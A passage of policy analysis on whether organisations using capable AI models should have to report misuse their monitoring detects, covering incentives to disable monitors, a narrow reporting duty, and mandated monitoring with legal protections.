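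How companies would respond is uncertain. Banks have their own reasons to catch thieves and dishonest staff, so many would keep their monitors running. A small firm with no security team might be more tempted to switch its monitor off. Protection from lawsuits would encourage companies to keep their monitors on, as would lower penalties for those that found a problem themselves and reported it promptly.

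A narrow duty to report would probably do more good than harm. It could cover organisations but not people using a model at home. In the US, those people could often invoke their right not to incriminate themselves, which companies don't have. The first report could give only the victim, the method and the date, leaving out prompts and confidential client information. It could go to a cybersecurity agency or an independent recipient that could warn the victim, rather than to an AI provider with a commercial relationship to protect.

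Lawmakers could go further and require large companies to monitor the most capable models, so that companies could no longer legally avoid reporting by switching off the monitor. Lawmakers would have to exempt or specially protect lawyers' work, and write the rule so that American courts didn't treat the monitoring as a government search. Officials would also need a way to check that a company's monitor was running and that its staff were sending their work through it.
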